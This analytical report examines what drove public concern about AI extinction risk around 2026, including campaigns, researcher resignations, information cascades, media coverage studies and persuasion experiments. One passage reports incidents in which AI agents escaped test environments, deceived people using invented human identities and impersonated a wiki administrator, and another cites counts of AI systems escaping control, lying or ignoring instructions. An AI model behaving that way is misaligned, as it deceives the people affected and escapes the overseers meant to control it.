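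Documents or payments would be stronger evidence. The employees' letter acknowledged organisational help, so someone did coordinate it, but this doesn't show that anyone planned it before the break-out or that the signatories were insincere. On the other side, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* traced links shared by more than 80 influencers to Urban Legend, a marketing firm whose terms promise creators a fee for each click or sign-up. The influencers had promoted at least two dozen links about AI, mostly to articles. Some of these attacked "AI doomers", and only three urged caution. This is good evidence of paid promotion, but most of the paying clients remain unknown, and many of the articles were about chip exports or "woke" AI, not effective altruism.

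The money is hard to trace further. Innovation Council Action doesn't have to name its donors, and Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* found no record of the group spending directly on federal elections.

There is no good evidence that the attacks raised or lowered concern. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) suggests that hostility to AI grew after the attacks began, and cites Politico's poll on whether AI might destroy humanity. But that poll has no earlier wave to compare with, and Coxon's resignation is a confounder because it set off both the alarm and the attacks.

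The attacks could explain the gap between liberals and conservatives by having kept Republicans from worrying more. The gap could just as well have come from Republicans following Trump, who called the danger a hoax that same week, or it could have been opening before September. A pollster could test the attacks' effect by showing the memo's claims to a random half of a sample and then asking everyone how worried they are.

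The effective altruism movement seems to have survived. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that "We're on an up right now" and cited attendance at an October conference in New York (eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026)). But people may have attended out of curiosity about the movement rather than fear of AI, and many may have booked before the attacks began.

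### Outputs, reach and effect

Campaigners usually report what they produced and sometimes how many people saw it. Few have tried to measure their effect on what people believe or do.

| Campaign | Outputs | Reach | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI's briefings | Hundreds of meetings | At least 279 lawmakers | Strong for public statements, weak for beliefs, none for laws passed |
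| ControlAI's video collaborations | Several videos | Over a million views each for the largest | Over 2,000 emails from one small video, no measure of beliefs |
| Future of Life Institute's media funding | 30 projects | No overall figure | None |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | A book and public talks | Sales unknown | A small rise in worry at one talk, no visible jump in national polls |
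| PauseAI | Protests and recruitment | No reliable figure | An anecdotal report of sign-ups after one interview |
| Attacks on effective altruism | Thousands of posts and a memo | Large but unmeasured | None in either direction |

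## Why did some researchers' warnings spread and others not?

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a little-known 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, and his warning drew more than 100 million views within days. Better-known researchers had been giving similar warnings since 2023, but far fewer people had noticed. ControlAI's most popular paid videos drew fewer than two million views each.

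### Three warnings in ten weeks

The Future of Life Institute organised the open letter of March 2023, which asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 that month. More than 1,000 people had signed when the letter became public, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The total later passed 30,000, but no major laboratory paused.

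In April 2023, 69% of Americans told YouGov they would support a six-month pause. The question mentioned that technology leaders had signed a letter asking for one, which may have encouraged people to agree. Rethink Priorities, a research group with ties to effective altruism, found only about half in favour that spring and a quarter against. Neither figure measures fear of extinction, because the letter also raised concerns about propaganda and job losses, and people could support a pause for those reasons alone.

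At the beginning of May, Geoffrey Hinton left Google, where he had continued the research on neural networks that later won him a Nobel Prize. He acted alone and explained why in an interview with the New York Times. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Hinton wanted to speak freely about risk and no longer believed that general AI was decades away. He has put the odds of a catastrophe at 10% to 20%. No good poll shows how many people agreed with Hinton in particular.

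The Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on extinction at the end of the month. Hinton, Bill Gates and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, signed it. The statement proposed no policy, so people who disagreed about a pause could endorse it. Altman signed it, though he had not signed the March letter. In one poll, 70% of American voters agreed with the statement. Rethink Priorities found that about six in ten adults agreed and about a quarter disagreed.

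These polls show that many people agreed with the warnings, but not that the warnings had persuaded them. The Existential Risk Observatory's measure of awareness first rose between December 2022 and April 2023, before Hinton left Google and before the one-sentence statement, so neither can have caused that rise. The increase over the following year was small enough to be chance. The measure therefore shows no clear lasting effect from Hinton or the statement, although sampling error could hide an effect of several points.

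### Similar warnings with very different reach

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling superhuman AI, resigned in May 2024, the same month as the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril". Coxon posted a seven-part thread on the evening of September 8. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and accused them of "gambling with our lives".

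| Warning | Reach | Public opposition to data centres | AI break-outs already public | Support from colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leike, May 2024 | 6.1 million views | Barely measured | None | Sutskever left the same month |
| Sharma, February 2026 | About 1 million views in 48 hours | Becoming a majority | None | Nothing comparable to Coxon's |
| Employees' letter, July 2026 | No view count | A majority | The attack on Hugging Face | More than 1,100 signatures |
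| Coxon, September 2026 | Over 100 million views within days | A majority | Three major incidents | Senior safety staff at Anthropic |

According to the blogger paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), Coxon's thread had 169 million views by September 13, about 28 times as many as Leike's post. The counts cover different lengths of time, and X counts a view whenever a post appears on a screen, so few of those views may have involved reading the whole thread. One of Coxon's later posts had 24.1 million views when Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) reproduced it on September 10. If the 100 million refers to his opening post, roughly three-quarters of those views didn't lead to a view of the later post. But these problems are too small to explain a 28-fold difference, let alone the more than 100-fold difference in Sharma's case.

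Politicians also responded to Coxon unusually fast. Lichtenberg reports that within about 48 hours Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, had called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development, and a former British Treasury minister wanted an international treaty on superintelligence.

The wording of Leike's and Coxon's warnings differed more than Lichtenberg suggests in calling them "nearly identical". Leike complained about a company's priorities, which many people would have taken for an internal dispute. Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade", which is much easier for a stranger to understand and repeat. However, Hinton's warning was nearly as stark and he was far more famous, so wording can't be the whole explanation.

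### Anger about data centres

Lichtenberg's main explanation is that the public had turned against the AI industry for other reasons. When Hinton left Google, data centres weren't yet a political issue. Polling by Heatmap, Echelon Insights and Gallup in February and March 2026 found that opinion on data centres had moved from an even three-way split to majority opposition. By September, at least 71% of Americans opposed a data centre in their area, and 77% worried that data centres would raise electricity prices. The governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat who had welcomed the industry, had moved to pause or restrict construction.

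People angry about their electricity bills don't necessarily fear extinction, but they may be more willing to believe and share the worst about AI companies. The timing of the shift in public opinion fits Leike's small audience in 2024 and Coxon's large one in 2026. It fits Sharma's audience less well, because Sharma resigned just as opinion was turning and still got only about a million views.

Opposition to data centres roughly doubled at most, while views rose more than a hundredfold. This is a weaker objection than it seems, because small changes in people's willingness to share a post can have enormous effects. Suppose that 10,000 people see a post first, and that each viewer's sharing brings in R new viewers on average, where R is below 1. The total audience is then

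10,000 × (1 + R + R² + …) = 10,000 / (1 − R).

With R = 0.99, the post reaches a million people. With R = 0.9999, it reaches 100 million, even though each viewer passes it on to only about 1% more people. Real networks are less simple, because people see the same post repeatedly and the supply of new viewers runs out. Still, a slightly angrier public could keep a post spreading that would otherwise have faded.

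### The summer's incidents

People also had new reasons to take the warning seriously. In *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, Moody (2026) counted three major incidents in which AI agents had escaped their test environments and taken unauthorised actions. In one, during tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, agents deceived people with invented human identities. In another, which came to light only days before Coxon's thread, OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki as a message board and impersonated its administrator, using a nearly identical Cyrillic letter in the username. The headlines used the word "rogue", which Moody objects to because it makes software sound like a person.

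Early on the day Coxon resigned, people on X also began discussing a result by an unreleased OpenAI model on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. According to *What the Hell Happened This Week?* (Josh of Arc, 2026), the model had coordinated 10,000 agents for 88 hours, and much of the early discussion exaggerated what it had solved. Users who had just read that AI was making mathematical discoveries might well have found Coxon's forecast more believable. The two stories arrived so close together that view counts can't separate their effects.

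The letter by AI company employees is a useful comparison because it came only six weeks before Coxon's thread. When it was published, the public already opposed data centres, and the attack on Hugging Face was a week old. The signatories were far more senior than Coxon, and included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic. Yet in Lichtenberg's account, the letter didn't produce the same political response. Hostile opinion, a frightening incident and endorsement by insiders were therefore not enough to produce that response, at least for a letter that asked the government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" development. Coxon's message was blunter, and journalists had a single person to interview. He also benefited from six more weeks of news about misbehaving agents.

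### Colleagues who backed Coxon

After Coxon quit Anthropic in protest, the company and former colleagues largely confirmed the researcher's account. Employers and colleagues usually dispute such accounts. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported within hours that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's Alignment Science team, had said Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet for controlling superintelligent systems. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, two other safety researchers at the company, also supported Coxon's account, which Benton called "broadly accurate". Dario Amodei then said that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, but he also published a plan to keep building.

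These replies probably helped the story spread, because they gave journalists a second source, a number for the headline and a conflict inside a famous company. Hubinger's reply came early enough to have affected most of the eventual views. But some colleagues presumably spoke up because the thread had already spread widely. Zeteo's list of nine experts includes staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind who followed Coxon's example.

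Coxon also gave up money. Pearl (2026) reports in *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* that he left before his Anthropic shares vested, so he wouldn't profit if his warning raised the company's value. People tend to trust a warning more when the speaker gives something up to make it.

### What publicity help did Coxon have?

Coxon coordinated an exclusive story with the Wall Street Journal before he posted his thread, according to Lambert (2026) in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*. Lambert, an AI researcher who considers the probability of extinction too low to be worth discussing, also suspects that Coxon asked AI safety groups to amplify the thread, but gives no evidence. On the same day, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast, which made the week look like a coordinated campaign. Lambert calls it "opportunistic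 media coordination" and thinks that nobody involved, including Coxon, expected the thread to spread so far.

A more serious allegation is that DEY., a public relations firm that represents many prominent people in AI safety, was booking Coxon's interviews, although he had said he wasn't working with any outside organisation. The technology publication Pirate Wires reported this, and one source also told it that the firm had booked interviews for Nate Soares in advance, to overlap with Coxon's announcement. The forum user SmokingJoe (2026) reposted the outlet's summary as *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public*. The allegation relies on unnamed sources, so it is weaker evidence than a contract or emails would be. If the detail about Soares is true, somebody at the firm knew of the resignation beforehand.

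Goertzel (2026), an AI researcher who works on artificial general intelligence, argues in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* that Coxon was a long-time "doomer" who took jobs at AI companies and then chose when to speak out. He points out that Coxon was a fellow in 2021 at Newspeak House, a London college for political technology that had reportedly received grants from effective altruist funds. In 2022 Coxon is said to have received a $20,159 scholarship from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. Goertzel attributes the amount to the Capital Research Center's reading of the foundation's filings, but calls it "online gossip" because the individual records no longer seem to be public.

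Coxon's worry seems to predate his career. *Who is Jacob Coxon, the ex-Anthropic researcher warning AI could kill us* (2026) reports that he came across Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school. This is a reason to doubt that his work at the laboratories first alarmed him. It doesn't show that he took the jobs in order to quit them for publicity, and the three years he waited make that less likely. His colleagues' statements about Anthropic also didn't depend on where his beliefs came from.

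The publicity help does not explain the size of the audience well. Hinton also announced his departure through a major newspaper, and Soares and Yudkowsky gave a round of interviews for their book a year earlier with no visible effect on national polls. A firm that books television appearances can prolong a story, but most of what DEY. is said to have done for Coxon himself would have come after the thread was already spreading. The Wall Street Journal exclusive is more likely to have mattered, because it gave the thread an accompanying credible news story from the start.

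### How a warning can feed on its own popularity

The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described a process they called an availability cascade in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999). People tend to judge a danger by how easily an example comes to mind. Those who hear a warning repeatedly therefore find it more plausible and mention it to others, who then hear it more often too. Some people also join in because they don't want to seem ignorant or uncaring. Kuran and Sunstein called activists who deliberately try to start such cascades "availability entrepreneurs".

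Lichtenberg points out that a cascade can amplify a true warning as easily as a false one, so Coxon's very large audience is not evidence that his warning was more accurate than Sharma's or Hinton's.

Economists have a simpler model, the information cascade, in which everyone behaves rationally and the crowd can still go wrong. Suppose that people decide one after another whether to take a warning seriously. Each has a private hunch that is right 60% of the time and can see what everyone before them decided. If the first two people decide the same way, the third does best to copy them, even against a contrary hunch, and so does everyone afterwards. The first two are both right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and both wrong with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. If they disagree, their decisions cancel out and the next two people start afresh. The crowd therefore settles on the right answer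 with probability

0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16) ≈ 69%.

It settles on the wrong one 31% of the time, no matter how many people join later. Even if millions of people agree, they provide no more information than the two who started the run.

This model fits Hubinger, Marks and Benton less well than it fits people who shared Coxon's thread because it was popular. The three worked at Anthropic and could judge his account of the company for themselves. Politicians are harder to classify. Lambert suspects that many were taking up an issue that was already gaining attention. For a senator, however, 100 million views are evidence of what voters are discussing, though not of whether AI is dangerous.

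### The Music Lab experiment

Nobody can rerun September 2026 to see whether Coxon's thread would spread again. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts ran a similar test with songs in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). They built a website called Music Lab, where 14,341 visitors could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands.

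The researchers assigned visitors at random. One group saw only the names of the songs and bands, so its downloads measured each song's appeal without social influence. The rest entered one of eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every world began with the same songs and no downloads. If appeal alone decided success, the same songs should have been the most popular in all eight.

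The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the others could finish almost anywhere in a given world's ranking. "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, ranked 26th in the group without download counts, but came first in one world and 40th in another. Even a song in the top five for appeal had about a 50% chance of finishing in the top five in a given world. Download counts also widened the gap between hits and flops. In a second version of the experiment, in which the site listed songs in order of popularity, results varied more between worlds and the gap was wider still.

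In a follow-up with 12,207 participants, Salganik and Watts reversed the popularity rankings partway through, so that visitors saw the least popular songs at the top. Most of the false rankings became partly true as people downloaded what seemed popular, but the very best songs eventually regained their popularity.

X resembles the second version of Music Lab, because it displays view counts and promotes posts that are already doing well. An early share by one large account could therefore be much of the reason Coxon's thread spread while an equally good one was forgotten. But the experiment held the audience and the moment constant, whereas Leike, Sharma and Coxon posted months or years apart. It is good evidence that luck affects which of several similar warnings becomes famous, but it can't show how much of the gap between 2024 and 2026 was luck, because the public's mood also changed.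 If luck determined whose warning spread, and events had already made the public receptive, Coxon's own but-for contribution may be smaller than his view count suggests.

### Did the industry invent the fear?

Some critics think AI companies themselves spread the fear of extinction to advertise their products or win favourable rules. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) compares AI companies with tobacco companies, which called for more research whenever evidence of harm appeared. He argues that AI executives instead draw attention to enormous future dangers, which makes present problems such as discrimination and deepfakes look minor and lets the companies claim that only they can control what they have built.

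Kayser-Bril notes that Musk and other executives signed the pause letter and none of them paused. Musk had registered a new AI company, xAI, that same month. Kayser-Bril also argues that official documents, such as a US government one from 2016 and a European Commission one from 2021, didn't mention the collapse of society among AI's risks. But in September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the one-sentence statement on extinction, and moments later praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. Kayser-Bril attributes the statement to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, but the Center for AI Safety organised it and the two were among many signatories.

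The fear of AI is older than the companies now building it. Wiener, Good and Yudkowsky all wrote about the danger before DeepMind existed, and Musk and Altman warned about it before they co-founded OpenAI. OpenAI didn't sell access to a model until 2020, so these warnings can't have been advertisements for existing products, though fear of the danger may have helped Musk and Altman recruit people to a laboratory meant to address it.

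Companies could still exploit a fear they didn't invent, but the leaders of the largest technology companies have mostly dismissed talk of extinction. If it helped to sell AI, one would expect them to encourage it. Mark Zuckerberg called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid in 2016, and Jeff Bezos called the idea "overhyped" in 2018. Altman became more reassuring as OpenAI's business grew. In late 2023 he said, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct."

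Coxon, a former employee, wrote that executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press, and that he heard the same people express fear privately. A company that exaggerated the danger for publicity would sound more alarmed in public than in private. Coxon's report is one person's account of what others said, but he was in a position to hear them.

The argument about regulation is harder to settle. Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have imposed binding safety rules on the largest models. Their opposition counts against the idea that they wanted strict laws to keep out smaller rivals, but it is compatible with Kayser-Bril's version, in which companies prefer vague discussion of distant risks to any binding rule. If that was the plan, it partly backfired in Europe, where the final AI Act gave the makers of the most capable general-purpose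 models duties that were not in the Commission's 2021 draft.

Anthropic's reputation for caution may well be worth money. In November 2026, shortly before the company was due to go public, the Center for AI Safety joined a coalition that attacked it for warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it (Center for AI Safety, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company*, 2026). The timing suggests that the coalition expected investors to care about Anthropic's safety claims. An attack at that moment also makes it hard to see the Center as part of the company's advertising.

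Whatever their motives, the company leaders probably made the fear more prominent. If only academics had signed the sentence about extinction in May 2023, it would have received less coverage, and von der Leyen might not have repeated it four months later.

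## Did media coverage change what people believe?

Journalists were writing about people losing control of AI decades before company leaders signed a statement about extinction. Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, traced this worry through more than three million New York Times articles published between 1986 and 2016. They picked out over 8,000 paragraphs about AI or robots and paid three crowdsourcing workers per paragraph to rate how optimistic it was and mark any hopes or fears it expressed.

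The share of AI articles that mentioned a fear of losing control more than tripled between the 1980s and the 2010s. AI articles also became much more common from late 2009, so for both reasons readers came across the fear more often. But optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one, and the workers who labelled the articles found only 231 mentions of loss of control in 30 years, about eight a year. Some of those were probably mistakes, because Fast and Horvitz counted a fear if just one of three workers ticked it. When they checked this rule on another category, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the labels were wrong.

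Fast and Horvitz wrote that the cause of the growth in AI coverage was unclear. The growth followed both progress in neural networks and a front-page story about Horvitz's 2009 Asilomar panel. The panel was sceptical about loss of control, but a Times article from that year, apparently about the same meeting, described the computer scientists as "impressed and alarmed" by advances in the field. The panel may therefore have helped to publicise a fear that some of its members wanted to calm.

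A program trained on the workers' labels found a similar rise in Reddit comments between 2010 and 2015, so the trend was probably not limited to one newspaper. But Reddit users also read the news, so we can't tell whether journalists or the public worried first.

### The surge of 2023

Just before ChatGPT, leading American newspapers covered AI cautiously and focused more on its current uses than on speculative futures. *Disappointment or hype* (Vicsek et al., 2026) found this in an analysis of 208 articles from The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal in the year before the boom in generative AI.

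In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) compared 5,846 articles published on 18 of the most visited English-language news sites in the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's release. The average number of articles per month rose from 132 to 842. They used software to search the sentences that mentioned AI for language about danger. The share of articles containing such language rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, and words of warning became about three times as frequent relative to other language.

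These figures imply that articles mentioning danger rose from about 50 a month (132 × 0.377) to about 377 (842 × 0.448). If the share had stayed at 37.7%, the number would still have reached about 317. So more than four-fifths of the increase came from journalists writing more about AI, and the rest from a larger share of articles mentioning danger. The growth in volume may be somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers found the articles through Google, which may favour recent pages.

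Much of the danger language was not about extinction. Two people read a sample of 400 sentences with danger language and found that the share presenting AI as the source of the danger rose from about a third to about two-thirds. Ryazanov and colleagues attribute the change mainly to specific abuses, such as fraud and cheating in exams. Broad or unspecified threats also rose, from about 15% of the sentences to nearly 30%.

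*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used the AI model GPT-4o to sort 16,312 articles about AI's harms by type of harm. The articles were published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Existential risk, including loss of control, appeared in 7.24% of them, compared with 50.6% for harms to society, such as job losses and election manipulation, and 32.9% for legal problems, such as privacy violations. These articles came from a larger set of 42,853 about AI, so fewer than 3% of that set mentioned existential risk.

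The count is approximate because GPT-4o put about 15% of a test sample of harms into a plainly wrong category, and the researchers could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, often due to paywalls. But these problems would not easily explain a gap as large as the one between 7% and 51%.

Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk in 9.1% of their articles on AI's harms, compared with 6.8% for left-leaning ones. A second study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), found a similar contrast within the United States. When right-leaning outlets covered failures of AI safety, they focused on extinction and loss of control, while left-leaning outlets wrote about chatbots with weak guardrails. Worry about extinction later grew among liberals rather than conservatives, the opposite of what this coverage would suggest.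 Both studies stop in October 2024, so coverage may have changed before worry grew.

### Did the press feed a panic?

Nirit Weiss-Blatt argued in Techdirt that extinction fears took over media coverage of AI in 2023. In her account, a New York Times columnist's unsettling conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot that February led news outlets to compete for the most outlandish headline, and the competition peaked in June, when Time magazine put "The end of humanity" on its cover. She also accused journalists of repeating warnings from the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety without examining who funded those groups.

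Weiss-Blatt has good evidence that alarm attracts readers. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, she reports that a Guardian article on AI's worst-case scenarios had five times as many readers as one on the best-case scenarios. Microsoft's chief technology officer called the Bing story one of the most-read in the history of The New York Times. She wants reporters to tell readers who is giving a warning, what ideas influenced it and who pays for that person's work.

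Journalists she interviewed gave other reasons for the tone. Ryan Heath, then at Axios, said that one of the main purposes of news is to hold people to account, and praising a company for good AI doesn't do that. Matthew Hutson of The New Yorker thought AI differs from earlier technologies because it might act as an agent. Benj Edwards of Ars Technica pointed out that everyone has grown up with films about AI taking over. These reasons could explain the tone without any donor's involvement, though a donor could still influence which experts reporters call.

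The counts are a stronger reply, because if existential risk had taken over coverage, it should have appeared in far more than 7% of articles about AI's harms. Nielsen (2024), a scholar of journalism, acknowledges plenty of sensational stories about killer robots but thinks research points to a different problem. He argues that industry sources tend to lead the coverage and that journalists often repeat their claims about what AI can do. His complaint is about hype, but readers who believe exaggerated claims about AI's abilities might also find warnings about extinction more plausible.

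However, a few weeks of intense coverage in mid-2023 might not show up in an average over 27 countries and nearly three years. The average also gives a Time cover the same weight as a short item on an inside page. The evidence is therefore consistent with a brief burst of prominent, alarming headlines, but not with a press that wrote mostly about extinction.

### Why more stories don't prove more influence

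Even a perfect count of news stories could not show that they changed anyone's mind, because events can affect both coverage and beliefs. According to OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), people reported more than 300 incidents in July 2026 in which AI systems escaped control, lied or ignored instructions, nearly twice as many as in June. Such incidents are a confounder because they give journalists more to write about and can also frighten people who hear of them from colleagues or see an AI system misbehave at work.

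Editors respond to readers too. *The guarded engagement loop* cites evidence that negatively worded headlines attract more readers, which gives outlets a financial reason to print them. If something other than media coverage makes people worried, they will click on more stories about AI risk, and editors will commission more. According to The Conversation's *How apocalypse became a secular as well as religious idea*, the political scientists Christopher Wlezien and Stuart Soroka argue that media reflect public opinion more than they direct it. Their work was mostly about views on government policy, but they think the finding applies more widely.

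A test of Weiss-Blatt's charge would have to compare the actual coverage with calmer reports of the same events, rather than with no coverage.

Researchers can avoid the problem of reverse influence by randomising which stories outlets publish or, much more easily, which stories individuals read.

### Three experiments with 10,800 people

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments, run between February and June 2024, that randomised what people read. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to select favourable results afterwards.

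Three of the four groups saw five headlines with short introductions. One group read about existential risks, one about immediate risks and one about benefits. The fourth, the control group, saw no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the groups' headlines would differ in content but not in style.

Participants then rated AI's existential risks, immediate harms and benefits. Some questions were about AI's capability to cause an outcome, and others were about the likelihood of the outcome within ten years or its impact if it occurred. The table gives the effect of the existential-risk headlines on average ratings. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing 69 registered hypotheses, because with that many tests a few will look significant by chance.

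| Rating | Scale | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
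| Impact of immediate harms | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Five headlines raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, or about 6% of the range from the lowest to the highest answer. The effect is small, but the evidence for it is good because it appeared in two large experiments with a control group. On the ten-point scale, the effect was only about 3% of the range and was no longer significant after the correction.

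Many critics of extinction warnings fear that such warnings distract people from the harm AI already does. *Big bang, low bar* quotes an editorial in the journal Nature that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". If the critics were right, the existential-risk headlines should have lowered the ratings of immediate harms. The only result consistent with this is a fall of 0.42 in the second experiment, which narrowly missed significance after the correction. The larger third experiment found a slight rise, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so any true fall in that sample was probably small.

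In every group, participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. They rated the potential impact of the two about equally.

The experiments count against distraction in individual readers, but as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, they leave open whether warnings about extinction divert funding, expertise or regulators' attention. A ministry with ten staff, for example, may have to choose between two risks even if voters can worry about both. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* therefore goes too far in treating the experiments as proof that the distraction claim is untrue.

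### Before-and-after tests of real news items

The Existential Risk Observatory tested actual articles and videos instead of rewritten headlines. In its first study, in December 2022, it ran ten surveys of 50 people each in the United States and the Netherlands. Participants answered the Observatory's open question about causes of human extinction and estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction within a century. They then read or watched one item and answered again.

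On average, 40% of participants mentioned AI for the first time or ranked it higher after seeing the item, with a range of 26% to 64% across individual items. The average estimate of the chance of extinction from AI rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Existential Risk Observatory's *AI X-risk in the News* describes seven more surveys of 50 Americans in April 2023. Every item again raised the average estimate, by about 4 to 11 percentage points. Concern on a 0-to-10 scale rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points.

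These effects look much larger than those in the Zurich experiments, but there was no control group. Someone who has just watched a video about AI and extinction will naturally think of AI when asked about extinction again a few minutes later. Participants could also guess what the researchers hoped to find and adjust their answers. A control group could have watched a video about asteroids and answered the same questions twice. If 10% of that group had also moved AI up their lists, the videos about AI would account for only 30 of the 40 percentage points.

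The Existential Risk Observatory's definition of success makes this problem worse. When it counted changes in individual estimates, it treated any rise as a success and any fall as "no effect". Suppose a useless video leaves half of the participants' answers unchanged, while the other half drift up or down at random. A quarter of all participants would count as successes. The average estimate doesn't have this flaw, because falls cancel out rises.

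The surveys are also too small to rank news outlets. In April 2023 an item from The Economist raised awareness in 52% of participants, while Fox News items did so in about 30%. With 50 people in each survey, the 95% interval for that 22-point gap runs from about 3 to 41 points. The Observatory suggests that people respond more to outlets they trust, which is plausible. But a reader of the first study warned that people on Prolific are unusually liberal and educated. Fox News might raise awareness more among its own viewers.

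### Which message would make people act?

The Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to press for AI regulation, tested whether warnings make people want to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four messages and chose the ones most and least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition. A message scores well if people choose it as the most likely more often than as the least likely.

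Jobs ranked first among the themes and children second. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, inequality and mental health did worse, and existential risk came last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, but it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

This method measures relative appeal, so one theme has to come last even if all six are persuasive. It also records what people think would persuade them, not whether they sign anything. Three messages are a small sample of the ways to describe a risk. One unpopular message about an AI therapist accounted for most of mental health's poor result, and without it the theme's average score was zero. Extinction might also have scored higher with better messages, although its low rank across so many groups suggests that wording isn't the only problem.

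### How the results fit together

The three sets of results are compatible because they concern different things. Hoes and Gilardi measured what people think AI could do, the Observatory mostly measured whether AI comes to mind, and Trippenbach and colleagues measured which messages people find most motivating. A woman might read that AI could cause extinction, find that slightly more believable and mention it in a survey that afternoon, yet still be more willing to sign a petition about AI's threat to her job.

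The experiments also fit the national polls, in which awareness rose much more clearly than concern after 2023. But the tests that found large effects on awareness were the ones without a control group, so it is plausible but not established that news stories produced this pattern.

### From an experiment to a whole country

A rough estimate of a story's effect on national opinion multiplies three numbers:

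change in the share of people who are worried = reach × effect × persistence

Reach is the share of adults who see a story. Effect is the difference in the share who are worried between people who see it and a control group. Persistence is the fraction of that difference that remains later.

In an invented example, a magazine's cover story reaches 10% of adults. A randomised test finds that 58% of people who read it are worried, compared with 50% of those who don't, so the effect is eight percentage points. Half of the effect remains after six months. The story has then raised national concern by

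0.10 × 0.08 × 0.5 = 0.004,

or 0.4 percentage points, far too little for an ordinary poll to detect. If 70% of its readers would otherwise have met the same warning elsewhere and reacted in the same way, the magazine's but-for contribution is only 0.12 points.

A full year of coverage might reach 80% of adults, which would add 3.2 points if the effect and persistence were the same. But any of these numbers that comes from an experiment is uncertain.

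Experiments show people stories that many would skip in ordinary life. People who choose to read about extinction may already be worried, so a story would have less room to change their minds. The same problem applies to sponsored videos. On the other hand, by 2024 Hoes and Gilardi's control group had already been through more than a year of headlines about AI. Their experiments measured the effect of five more headlines, which may be much smaller than the effect of the first story someone reads.

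How long these effects last is mostly guesswork. The Observatory cites earlier research in which about half of such effects lasted, but it tested people only immediately after exposure. Fading effects may be one reason concern fell during 2024, after the burst of headlines in 2023.

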